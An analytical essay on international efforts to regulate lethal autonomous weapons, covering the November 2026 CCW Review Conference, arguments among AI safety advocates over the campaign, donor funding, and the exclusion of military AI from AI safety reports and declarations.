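The expert group ended its mandate with a final report, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. The next decision was up to the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November.

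Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A coalition of 50 states, including France and Germany, had called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The Guardian also reported that the United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law.

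On the Monday, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, speak. The conference could not adopt its agenda, and much of the work moved into informal sessions, where Russia had no veto. The United States proposed five more years of talks aimed at optional guidelines. Along with Russia and Israel, it argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

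*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, delegations had put square brackets, which mark disagreement, around every operative part. The text now offered "consider and formulate", which would have repeated the 2023 mandate, as an alternative to "negotiate". Under another qualified sentence, the future protocol would mainly restate existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

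On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", an odd term because the CCW is itself a framework to which protocols belong. According to talk among delegates, the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. During the night the pro-treaty majority made a series of concessions. It first replaced the protocol with "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", then dropped the presumption. At about two in the morning the draft still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

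The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The government experts will report in 2028. The parties did not decide whether the instrument will be binding, and turning it into a protocol would require consensus at a future meeting.

The verb matters less than the kind of document the mandate names. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the finished treaty in December 2024. The Geneva decision calls only for an "instrument", which could be a treaty, a set of guidelines or a declaration, and Russia and the United States can each veto the choice.

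### Where the reports differ

News organisations agreed on the wording of the outcome but not on how to describe it. The Guardian wrote that the talks had collapsed. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament after more than ten years of talks. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used the same words but acknowledged that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible, because the conference failed to agree on what most members wanted, but the new mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023, which asked only for "elements of an instrument".

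Estimates of how many states wanted a binding treaty vary. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), said around 100. Swissinfo said nearly 100, the Guardian said more than 100, and Stop Killer Robots had counted more than 120 in August. The campaign's figure includes any state that had indicated support, which takes less commitment than arguing for a particular mandate at the conference. "Around 100" is the safest figure for the conference. If all of those states belong to the existing treaty, they are a large majority of its 128 parties.

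The reports also differ on which countries opposed a binding mandate. Reuters named Russia, the United States and Israel. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey had also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument", although both had joined the October call for a strict mandate. Russia's objections were the most visible and came last, so they dominate the accounts of the final night. The lists suggest that even if Russia had given way, the United States and probably several of its allies would still have opposed a binding mandate. Some of these countries may have found Russia's objections convenient.

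Reuters also reported that Russian objections had forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and that some observers and former military officials now favoured a process outside the CCW. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to begin by the end of 2026, but they will not have begun when he leaves office at the end of that year.

### What the campaign achieved

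The campaign helped put the subject on the agenda quickly. *Losing Humanity* appeared in November 2012, and within a year the CCW had agreed to hold talks. Some discussion would probably have happened anyway, since Alston had already raised the subject at the UN and the Pentagon was then writing its directive. But the Pentagon was not proposing international rules, and no government seems likely to have pressed for them so early without the campaign. The campaign's members also supplied much of the vocabulary, including "killer robots", which appears in almost every headline about the talks, and "meaningful human control", for which the British and American governments have long preferred other terms.

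Fourteen states supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2016, and around 100 supported binding rules of some kind in 2026, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The campaign had changed its request in the meantime. Its *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2019) combined a general duty to keep meaningful human control with bans on some weapons and obligations for the rest, a structure much like the one the Red Cross proposed in 2021. Part of the growth in support therefore came from asking for less.

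The campaign and the talks have not produced a treaty, or even formal negotiations on one. No major arms producer is known to have given up an autonomous weapon because of the campaign, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. The campaign has also largely lost the chance to act before the weapons exist. In 2016 governments agreed that they did not yet exist. Ten years later, according to the Associated Press, activists say that armies have used armed drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.

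### Whether a ban was the wrong goal

In November 2026 the majority was no longer asking for a ban. By Friday night it was asking for permission to negotiate an instrument that might include some prohibitions, and it did not get that either. This counts against the view of some critics that, because a ban was unattainable, a modest proposal would have achieved more. A campaign that had asked for moderate binding rules from the start would probably have met the same objections from Moscow and Washington.

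The talks might have achieved more by pursuing non-binding measures, such as common testing standards or notice of exercises with autonomous drones. The United States was offering talks on optional guidelines, and Founders Pledge, which advises donors, has argued for confidence-building measures over a ban. Campaigners regard such offers as stalling, and after thirteen years they have reason to. Nobody knows whether the military powers would have accepted practical restraints if the talks had concentrated on them in 2014, when fewer of those powers had programmes to protect.

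A different criticism is that the campaign chose the wrong target. Even the treaty that most states wanted in Geneva would not have covered decision-support systems such as Lavender, and the name "killer robots" encouraged people to imagine a machine that fires without permission. Human Rights Watch's 2012 definition was broader than the slogan, since it included weapons under nominal supervision. States narrowed the subject while seeking a description they could all accept. The campaign has since widened its concern, and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, complained after the conference that armies were already using "AI in the targeting cycle". But the mandate that runs until 2028 is still about lethal autonomous weapons.

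People from the AI safety field were present at these talks, contrary to the AI Now Institute's description of the field as "silent". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, complained to the Associated Press that states were content to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". His colleague Anna Hehir blamed a minority of states as the conference ran out of time.

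Campaigners who have given up on the CCW now have two models. A group of willing states could write a treaty on their own, as Canada and its partners did with landmines, or the General Assembly could set up negotiations by majority vote, as it did on cybercrime. Either way, the treaty would probably begin without Russia, the United States and Israel, and would have to influence them through stigma and the choices of their allies and suppliers. The landmine ban worked this way for many years, and even some states that never signed it stopped laying mines. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving, because they wanted mines for their borders with Russia and Belarus.

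## The argument among AI safety advocates over autonomous weapons

The Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015, and many of the people who built modern AI signed its appeals. Others in the AI safety field objected that the weapons might do some good, or that the effort would be better spent elsewhere.

### Letters, a pledge and a film

In July 2015 the institute published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers warned of an arms race and asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. More than 1,000 AI experts signed it that month. Amodei and colleagues cited this letter.

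A second letter, sent to the UN's experts on autonomous weapons in August 2017, had 116 signatories, including Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Common Dreams' *Demanding Ban on Killer Robots* (2017) reported it as a call for a ban, but Morris (2017) noted that the explicit request for a ban came from the accompanying press release. The letter itself was more cautious, warning of a "third revolution in warfare" and urging strict oversight.

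Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) agreed that nobody should ever leave the decision to take a human life to a machine, and promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. According to Common Dreams (2018), they included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype. Tallinn had also helped to found the institute and is one of the AI safety field's largest private donors. The pledge now has 5,218 signatures.

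These names count against the charge of silence, but they are weaker evidence of sustained work, because promising not to build autonomous weapons did not commit a laboratory head to studying them.

The institute reached a much larger audience with *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film that it released in November 2017 and that several million people watched. In the film, as Turchin describes it in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a drone weighing about 100 grams recognises a particular person, attaches itself to his head and explodes, and terrorists later send such drones into a university. Paul Scharre responded with an article telling readers not to fear slaughterbots. Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others replied at length that governments might well have reasons to build large drone armies, that small drones are hard to defend against, and that terrorists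 could obtain them in quantity.

### Bogosian's defence of AI weapons

A week after the 2017 letter, Kyle Bogosian urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, not to support the institute's campaign in a post titled *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*. Bogosian had served in a field artillery unit and disclosed that he was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army.

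Bogosian first addressed the idea that a machine's decision to kill is worse than a soldier's. In an artillery strike, an officer asks for fire on a position, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, and a gun crew fires. No one person weighs the morality of the killing. When a unit kills the wrong people, blame often falls on the commander who set its procedures, and Bogosian thought it could fall on a weapon's engineers in the same way.

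This is a fair description of soldiers, but it does little to weaken the Red Cross's position, which assigns the legal judgment to the commander who orders the attack, not the gunner. Somebody checked those coordinates in the artillery strike, whereas a weapon that finds its own targets gives the fire direction centre no coordinates to check.

Bogosian next took up the claim that leaders will start more wars if they can send machines instead of soldiers. In 2017 he thought this could either raise or lower total deaths. In a longer essay of November 2019 he gave a simpler argument. If civilians are half of a war's dead, replacing every soldier on both sides with a machine halves the deaths, so total deaths would rise only if wars became more than twice as frequent. If civilians are three-quarters of the dead, wars would have to become more than a third more frequent. Bogosian thought both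 increases unlikely.

Both thresholds assume that the two sides automate together. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry about wars in which only the attacker automates, where the result is very different. Bogosian's figures for the Iraq war are 4,800 dead in the American-led coalition, 35,000 dead Iraqi combatants and 100,000 dead civilians. Replacing the coalition's troops with machines would have prevented 4,800 of about 140,000 deaths, so an increase of less than 4 per cent in the number of such wars would cancel the benefit. Bogosian's separate answer for these wars was that Western stability operations did good at least half the time, so a greater willingness to mount them was not clearly bad. Readers who disagree with him about Iraq and Afghanistan have little reason to accept his conclusion about the weapons.

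Bogosian also doubted that autonomous weapons would make crises more dangerous. He argued that armies would adopt machines only when they made no more mistakes than people, and that a government can accept compensation for a destroyed machine more easily than for a dead soldier. A commenter objected that machines might make fewer small errors but more huge ones, and imagined American and Chinese weapons starting the kind of "flash war" that UNIDIR had described a year earlier. Bogosian replied that this would require automating command up to the level of whole theatres of war, and that armies automate slowly. In the seventy years after the Second World War, tank crews had shrunk from six to four and destroyer crews from 350 to 250.

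Finally, Bogosian argued that military projects would benefit AI safety by being a good place to develop standards for other AI, because nobody demands more reliability than the people who build machines to kill. But the US Air Force fielded the Predator drone despite its failed tests, which is a reason to doubt his claim about reliability.

A reader asked Bogosian what would stop a defeated president who still controlled a robot army from staying in office, since human soldiers might refuse to help but machines would not. Bogosian first answered that machines capable of this would probably have a decent moral compass. But the comment changed his emphasis, and by 2019 he had concluded that who controls the weapons in a domestic power struggle was a more important and more neglected question than accidents or moral dilemmas.

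Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) also saw possible benefits in autonomous weapons. *The Future of War* examined the arguments on both sides and whether weapons programmed with ethical rules could make warfare more ethical.

### Aguirre's case for taking part

In November 2020 Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended the institute's campaign on autonomous weapons in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI safety appeared. He had a strong impression that some effective altruists doubted the subject's importance, but he had never seen their argument in writing. A reader pointed him to Bogosian's two essays.

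Aguirre began by setting aside cyberweapons and software that helps people with strategy or with identifying targets, a category that includes decision-support systems such as Lavender. He was least worried by weapons that attack crewed vehicles, and knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit automatic missile defences on ships. The institute's main concern was weapons that hunt people.

Aguirre argued to the AI safety field that governing these weapons is practice for governing general AI. Both involve races between rivals, secrecy, and the danger of people losing control. Early versions of both are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent. Civilian bodies that write rules for AI usually leave out military matters to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the hardest part. Aguirre thought autonomous weapons offered the easiest success available,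 because the public disliked them, few companies yet profited from them, and AI researchers were nearly unanimous in opposing them. The Future of Life Institute also raised this idea with Scharre in a podcast, where the host called the weapons a possibly critical first step in international cooperation on AI.

The Geneva talks have continued for another six years without leading to treaty negotiations. This does not refute Aguirre, who claimed only that success would set a precedent. But if regulating autonomous weapons was the easy case, the lack of progress is discouraging for the harder one it was meant to prepare for.

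Aguirre also argued that small anti-personnel drones would be weapons of mass destruction, by which he meant weapons that let one person kill many without an army. He supposed that a drone costs $100 to make and that half of them fail, so each death costs $200, which he doubled to $400 to cover delivery. Killing 100,000 people would then cost $40 million. The drones might fit into one shipping container, which is plausible, since 200,000 drones weighing 100 grams each would total 20 tonnes. Unlike a nuclear bomb, they would leave the city standing and could pick out victims by ethnicity or uniform, which he thought made their use more likely.

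Bogosian answered in the comments that the cheapest drones could fly only about 100 metres, that the noise would send people indoors, and that nobody seemed to be developing such weapons three years after the film. Aguirre pointed to the Turkish Kargu drone. The following spring a UN report suggested that Kargu drones had attacked fleeing soldiers in Libya without human control.

Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* compares Aguirre's estimate with the war in Ukraine, where a drone can evidently kill a Russian soldier for around $1,000, two and a half times his figure. The comparison could err in either direction, because soldiers are harder to kill than the unprotected civilians Aguirre had in mind and human pilots steer most of Ukraine's drones. But it shows that his estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude.

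### The sum about nuclear war

Aguirre gave most weight to escalation. Like UNIDIR, he expected armies to favor weapons whose behavior an enemy could not predict, and he feared that these weapons would set one another off before anyone could intervene. He then tried to show that even a slight increase in the chance of nuclear war would outweigh the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons save.

Suppose a war between human armies kills *N* soldiers and has a probability *Pₕ* of growing into a nuclear war that kills *M* people. The expected number of deaths is *N* + *PₕM*. If machines do the fighting, the soldiers survive but the probability of nuclear war becomes *Pₐ*, and the expected number is *PₐM*. The machines therefore cost lives on balance when *PₐM* is greater than *N* + *PₕM*, which is the same as

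*Pₐ* − *Pₕ* > *N*/*M*.

If *N* is 50,000 and *M* is one billion, the threshold is one in 20,000, or 0.005 of a percentage point.

Aguirre printed the difference in deaths as (*Pₐ* − *Pₕ*)(*M* − *N*), but subtracting one of his totals from the other gives (*Pₐ* − *Pₕ*)*M* − *N*. His version counts any rise in the chance of nuclear war as a net loss, when the rise actually has to exceed a threshold. If machines raised the chance by one in a million, his formula would give about 1,000 extra deaths, while the correct one gives 49,000 lives saved. His conclusion still holds for any rise much above one in 20,000, which is very small.

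Bogosian disputed the inputs. About 87,000 people a year were then dying in wars that involved a state. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades. With that figure for *N*, the threshold becomes about one in 1,500. But he acknowledged that the risk of nuclear escalation now seemed much more important to him than some of the direct effects he had been counting.

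The argument then depends on whether autonomous weapons raise the chance of nuclear war, and the evidence that they do is thin. Aguirre cited analyses by UNIDIR, the RAND Corporation and Scharre that describe how they could, but nobody has measured the effect. The estimates he quoted for the chance of a nuclear war between great powers in the next few decades ranged from 0.5 to 20 per cent, which is too uncertain for anyone to detect a change of one in 20,000. Autonomous weapons could also lower the risk. Bogosian, for example, argued that a clash without dead soldiers is easier to settle. Rorvig's *Militaries are going autonomous. But will AI lead to new wars?* (2026) quotes a RAND study of July 2025, which found that AI's net effect "may tend toward strengthening rather than eroding international stability". Rorvig thinks the arguments behind such findings need more scrutiny, and RAND was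 assessing AI in general rather than weapons that choose their own targets.

Aguirre's arithmetic applies equally if autonomous weapons make nuclear war less likely. Reducing the probability by one in 20,000 would save an expected 50,000 lives, in addition to the soldiers' lives. His calculation is a good reason to study escalation first, but it can't show whether autonomous weapons raise or lower the risk. For that, he relied on the judgment that faster and less predictable machines make crises worse. That judgment is reasonable, but Bogosian was also right that people have been poor at forecasting the effects of new weapons.

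### The objections on LessWrong

On LessWrong, several readers thanked Aguirre but disagreed with him about the treaty. One thought it at least 30 per cent likely that the first sufficiently powerful general AI would come from people trying to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services, in which case a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. Aguirre agreed that his work would then set less of a precedent and civilian bodies such as the OECD would matter more, but he wanted to prepare for both cases because nobody knew which would arise. So far the reader's scenario looks more accurate, because commercial companies have built the leading models. But armies then wanted to use those models, and in early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the limits the company placed on military use.

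The same reader feared that a treaty would use up goodwill. If governments imposed a pointless and costly rule on military machine learning, AI companies would expect more of the same and resist later rules that mattered. Aguirre doubted that the supply of goodwill is fixed. In his experience, one agreement creates precedents and machinery for the next. He added that, if he had to choose, a treaty on powerful AI would clearly be more important than one on weapons. They did not resolve the disagreement, since neither offered evidence about how companies or governments had behaved after earlier treaties.

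Another reader objected to regulation more generally, arguing that laws have to be simple, attract people who profit from them, and are much harder to repeal than to pass. The reader thought anyone campaigning for a law should first show that a particular text would do more good than harm. The reader complained that the institute had instead made viral videos with "little nuanced analysis", and worried that exaggeration about autonomous weapons would lose the field the trust it would need later for rules on AI alignment. Aguirre replied that there is no neutral default, because armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons in any case, and that some good policies make sense for a country only if its rivals adopt them too. He compared the proposal with the bans on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in space, which in his view had made the world safer without harming industry. The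 reader thought the space treaty was a mess whose vagueness now obstructs business in orbit and beyond.

The demand for a text was reasonable in 2020, when the Red Cross had not yet published its proposal. It has less force now that there are detailed drafts to criticise. The LessWrong readers also dismissed the requirement for a human in the loop as a formality, a complaint that has held up and that Khlaaf and Simmons-Edler's group later made too. The readers, however, used it to argue for leaving the subject alone.

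Another reader thought the effort could only delay killer drones, since universities, farm-equipment makers and Amazon were all developing the navigation software such drones need. Aguirre accepted that nobody could keep the weapons from determined amateurs forever, but he wanted to prevent an open race between major powers, whose programmes could produce weapons on a scale no amateur could match.

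### Could drones cause a global catastrophe?

Soon after the film appeared, Turchin, who studies existential risk, estimated the worst case, which matters to people who rank problems by scale. He assumed one self-destroying drone for each of ten billion people. At $30 each, the price of the cheapest camera drones then on sale, the drones would cost $300 billion before delivery, and they could fly only a kilometre or two. He assumed a superpower would spend at most $100 billion, so each drone would have to cost no more than $10, even at perfect efficiency.

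Turchin used the common objections to derive four conditions under which drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk: general AI arrives late compared with cheap robotics, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lag behind, and the great powers adopt swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians. He put the chance of human extinction through swarms at about 1 per cent, a guess with no calculation behind it, but thought it much more likely that drones would contribute to a collapse of civilisation during a world war. The condition about general AI looks harder to meet now, given how fast AI has advanced since.

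Turchin also answered Bogosian's argument that a superintelligent AI would have so many ways to seize power that robot armies would make little difference to it. He wrote that a less capable AI might have to use existing weapons, and that if a large robot army were ready, the program that turned it on humanity could be a few lines long.

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers connected with Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined the question more thoroughly in 2022. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people in several regions within a few years. The attack on a city that Aguirre described would kill a tenth of that number.

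They also checked Aguirre's prices. An American B61 nuclear bomb costs an estimated $4.9 million, a Minuteman III missile with its warheads $48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million. By comparison, $40 million for 100,000 deaths is somewhat poor value, but a state that cannot obtain uranium or plutonium might still find it attractive. They thought production was the tighter limit. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones, 40 per cent of all the consumer drones sold in 2020. A 2019 forecast expected armies to buy only 2,000 attack drones in the following decade.

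The war in Ukraine has made that forecast outdated. Ukraine alone now builds millions of drones a year, so factories are a much weaker barrier than they seemed in 2022. The remaining arguments are that nuclear-armed states have little need for a second way to destroy cities, and that a million small drones are hard to deliver across several regions at once.

Maas and colleagues described six ways in which AI in and around nuclear weapons could make nuclear escalation more likely, and concluded that it had a much higher potential for global catastrophe than drone swarms. SIPRI had covered this subject between 2019 and 2020.

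Their chapter also says that their own field, research on global catastrophic risk, had with only a few exceptions paid relatively little attention to military uses of AI. Researchers had studied the history of nuclear secrecy and arms control for lessons about advanced AI, but had seldom asked whether existing military AI might itself cause a global catastrophe. The chapter came two years before the AI Now Institute's complaint, and they had no motive to disparage their own field. Their assessment supports the milder charge of "comparatively little" attention.

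The people in the AI safety field who wrote about autonomous weapons had read arms-control research, even if technical alignment researchers mostly had not. Maas and colleagues used the count of 49 systems that could attack on their own from a SIPRI survey, which Turchin also cited, and Aguirre referred readers to UNIDIR on predictability and understandability.

### Founders Pledge and the money

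The donor adviser Founders Pledge took a position between the Future of Life Institute and its critics. In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, Ruhl (2022) agreed with Aguirre that the subject was important and neglected, but with the sceptics that a ban was the wrong remedy. "Killer robots" received more attention and money than anything else in the area, because the largest organisations worked on humanitarian questions. Few people studied automation bias, faster decisions or the effect on nuclear stability, and that work had even less funding.

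In Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, Christian Ruhl advised donors to focus on the states most likely to build the weapons rather than try to include every state, perhaps starting with bilateral talks. He recommended research on strategic risks and confidence-building measures, which in his view have a track record with weapons that armies find useful. SIPRI had made similar recommendations for nuclear risk in 2020. The outcome in Geneva in November 2026 supports his doubts about a treaty among 128 states but not his alternative, since the great powers have not adopted confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons either.

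That October, Founders Pledge set up a fund for global catastrophic risks. Ruhl's announcement, *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (2022), named autonomous weapon systems among the AI risks the fund would work on. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* listed $1.68 million in grants to ten projects, and none of the project descriptions mentions autonomous weapons.

| Purpose of the 2025 grants | Amount |
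|---|---|
| Unofficial dialogues, mostly between American, Chinese and Russian experts, on nuclear weapons and advanced AI | $930,000 |
| Research on how to end a nuclear war once it has started | $400,000 |
| Government capacity on AI and biological risks | $150,000 |
| Journalism about AI | $100,000 |
| Lessons on advanced AI for arms-control negotiators | $100,000 |

The dialogues fit Ruhl's advice to work with key states, and Founders Pledge credits earlier talks of this kind with helping to prepare the ground for Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's statement that humans should control nuclear launches. It also joined other funders in a consortium that gave $5.44 million to twelve projects on nuclear danger. The grants thus followed the report's reasoning about great-power war but did not address the subject of its title. Founders Pledge justified one of the smaller grants, for lessons for negotiators,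 by saying that most arms-control experts remain largely unaware of how quickly AI is improving, which reverses the usual accusation that AI safety overlooks military AI.

Founders Pledge's work on AI shows a similar pattern. Its 2024 guide for donors, *Navigating risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, has four funding priorities, and none is headed military AI. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports more than $1 million in grants and introduces the danger through cyberattacks and biological weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues criticise this emphasis, which is awkward coming from the donor adviser that argued most clearly that military AI was underfunded.

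80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people inspired by effective altruism, has interviewed Scharre about how competition could push people out of military decisions even if no army wants that. An interview draws attention to a subject, but it is a much smaller commitment than a grant programme or a place near the top of a list of careers.

### Choice or oversight

Bogosian argued in 2017 and 2019 that the field should stay out of the campaign against autonomous weapons, and readers on LessWrong did the same in 2020. They had thought about war and given reasons for not joining the campaign years before the AI Now Institute and Simmons-Edler's group made their complaints. Turchin, writing soon after Bogosian's first essay, reported that some in the AI safety community saw the weapons as a distraction from superintelligence.

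One technical researcher found Aguirre's essay fairly persuasive but did not expect it to affect his work, because he saw no problem in technical AI safety that was especially relevant to weapons. Aguirre suggested studying whether a system can be predictable to its owner and still be hard for an enemy to exploit. A commenter told him to drop the question, arguing that secure systems depend on behaviour that people understand and that anyone who has to align a general AI in the middle of a fight has already lost. That may be sound advice about general AI, but an army cannot avoid the question, since its weapons are always used against an opponent. The dismissal shows how a problem central to military AI could look like a side issue to someone who was thinking only about alignment.

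Aguirre had also heard people argue that criticising autonomous weapons would antagonise the US government and reduce the field's influence on other matters. He thought this was badly mistaken, because military planners were making errors for lack of advice from people who understood AI.

But only a handful of people put this scepticism in writing. Aguirre, whose organisation had campaigned for five years, had sensed it but had never read a statement of it. The many researchers who neither signed nor objected left no written reasons. They may have ranked the problems in the same way, or they may simply not have been interested.

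Autonomous weapons seem to have come up rarely on the EA Forum before 2026. The forum's *Autonomous weapon* page, which collects posts on the topic, lists twelve from August 2017 to the end of 2025. The list is incomplete, since it omits Ruhl's post of May 2022, but a fuller one would probably still average only a few a year. The page lists another fifteen posts from February to May 2026, most of them about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

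## Military use in AI safety agendas, summits and official reports

Forum posts and grants show what individuals and donors in the AI safety field thought about war. Official documents on AI safety allow a stricter check because they usually state their scope. Diplomats and civil servants wrote most of them, so they are better evidence about governments than about researchers. The main exception is the International AI Safety Report, which researchers write at governments' request.

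### What the drafters covered

At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments agreed to have scientists review what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the review. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots.

The first version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), appeared in May 2024. It contrasted general-purpose AI with "narrow" AI, which does one task or a few similar ones, and gave military applications as an example of narrow AI. It noted that lethal autonomous weapons were only "a very small subset" of military uses, and left all such topics to other forums. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated the exclusion almost word for word.

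This reasoning treats military AI as narrow AI. But an army that uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages is putting general-purpose AI to military use, a case that falls within both the promised scope and the exclusion of military uses.

The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable models. It drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the previous edition covered. Its statement of scope does not mention military use, either to include or to exclude it.

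The report's contents list gives a rough measure of its priorities. The eight sections on risks take up 51 pages. Loss of control over AI gets eight pages, and cyberattacks, manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and threats to human autonomy get seven each. No section is about armed forces. This count misses related material under other headings. For example, the summary reports that state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in cyber operations, and it describes automation bias as a danger to people's independent judgment.

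The writers almost certainly knew about the subject. Their senior advisers included Stuart Russell, who had argued publicly for controls on autonomous weapons, and Marietje Schaake, who had criticised governments for leaving warfare out of AI safety. Matthijs Maas, the lead author of the 2022 chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, was an informal reviewer.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and acknowledged that advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". The closest they came to mentioning war was a general welcome for work under way in unnamed "existing fora".

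The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which does not mention military use. The following day, a larger group of ministers issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", but the severe risks they described were models that escape human oversight and models that help "non-state actors" obtain chemical or biological weapons. They cited human rights law and the treaties on those weapons, but not the law of armed conflict.

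The Paris summit of February 2025 explicitly limited its statement to civil uses of AI. The limit appeared in a footnote to the draft that the Council of the EU (2025) circulated to delegations, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", and the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) kept it. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations had left this limit unstated. Even so, the Paris statement called for respect for humanitarian law, which applies only in armed conflict. A year later in New Delhi, the AI Impact Summit (2026) concentrated on access, skills, energy and economic growth, and its declaration does not mention the military.

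The two main AI laws explicitly exclude military use. The clause on scope in the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya as *Article 2*, bases the exemption on purpose, regardless of who carries out the work. A company that sells one model to both the public and an army must therefore obey the act for its public product, but the army's exclusively military use is exempt. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, explains in the report on its own AI convention that the treaty does not cover national defence.

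Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set four early priorities for testing: abilities that criminals or terrorists might exploit, harm to society, weak safeguards, and loss of control. It argued that only governments could test for national security risks, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. The priorities cover attackers and faulty systems, but not the British armed forces' own use of AI. According to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), the American institute's work also extended to national security. That term is broad enough to include military AI, but the institute's stated mission did not name the armed forces.

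| Document | Military use | Words that set the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report, May 2024 | Excluded | "covered in other fora" |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Excluded | "outside the scope of this report" |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Not mentioned in the statement of scope | "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities" |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Not mentioned | "Particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" |
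| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Not mentioned | "commercially and publicly available AI systems" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Not mentioned | "commercially or publicly available frontier AI models" |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Excluded | "relates to civil applications and use of AI only" |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Not mentioned | "the seven Chakras (pillars) of the AI Impact Summit" |
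| EU AI Act, 2024 | Excluded | "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Excluded | "matters relating to national defence" |
| British institute's founding paper, November 2023 | Not mentioned in its mission or test priorities | "the most advanced current AI capabilities and any future developments" |
| American institute's mission, May 2024 | National security included, armed forces not named | "national security, public safety, and individual rights" |

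None of the twelve documents lists a state's own military use of AI as part of its subject. Five explicitly exclude it, so their drafters must have considered it.

### Why they left it out

The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention leave out military uses largely because the two bodies have limited legal powers. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state alone. *Recital 24* of the act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, cites that rule and adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute puts national defence outside its work. The convention's drafters copied that wording and added that international law still applies to military AI.

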